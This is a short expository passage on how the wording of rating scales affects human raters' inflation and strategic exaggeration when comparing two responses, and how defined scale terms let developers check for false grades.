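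One group also read that its answer would not affect the freelancer's score. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of a group that used the same verbal scale without this reassurance, which suggests that concern for the score wasn't keeping ratings high. But ratings on the verbal scale were already much lower than on the numeric one, so the result doesn't show how the reassurance would have affected the inflated numeric ratings.

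Wording of this kind makes exaggeration unpleasant but no less effective. A rater who badly wants B to win can still call it the best response he has ever read. Whether he does depends on how much he gains, and his gain usually shrinks as the number of raters grows. The same reluctance to lie might therefore stop him in a large group but not in a small one.

Clear wording can also help a developer catch false answers. If the form reserves "much better" for cases where the other response contains a factual error, a reviewer can check for the error. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that the grade is wrong.
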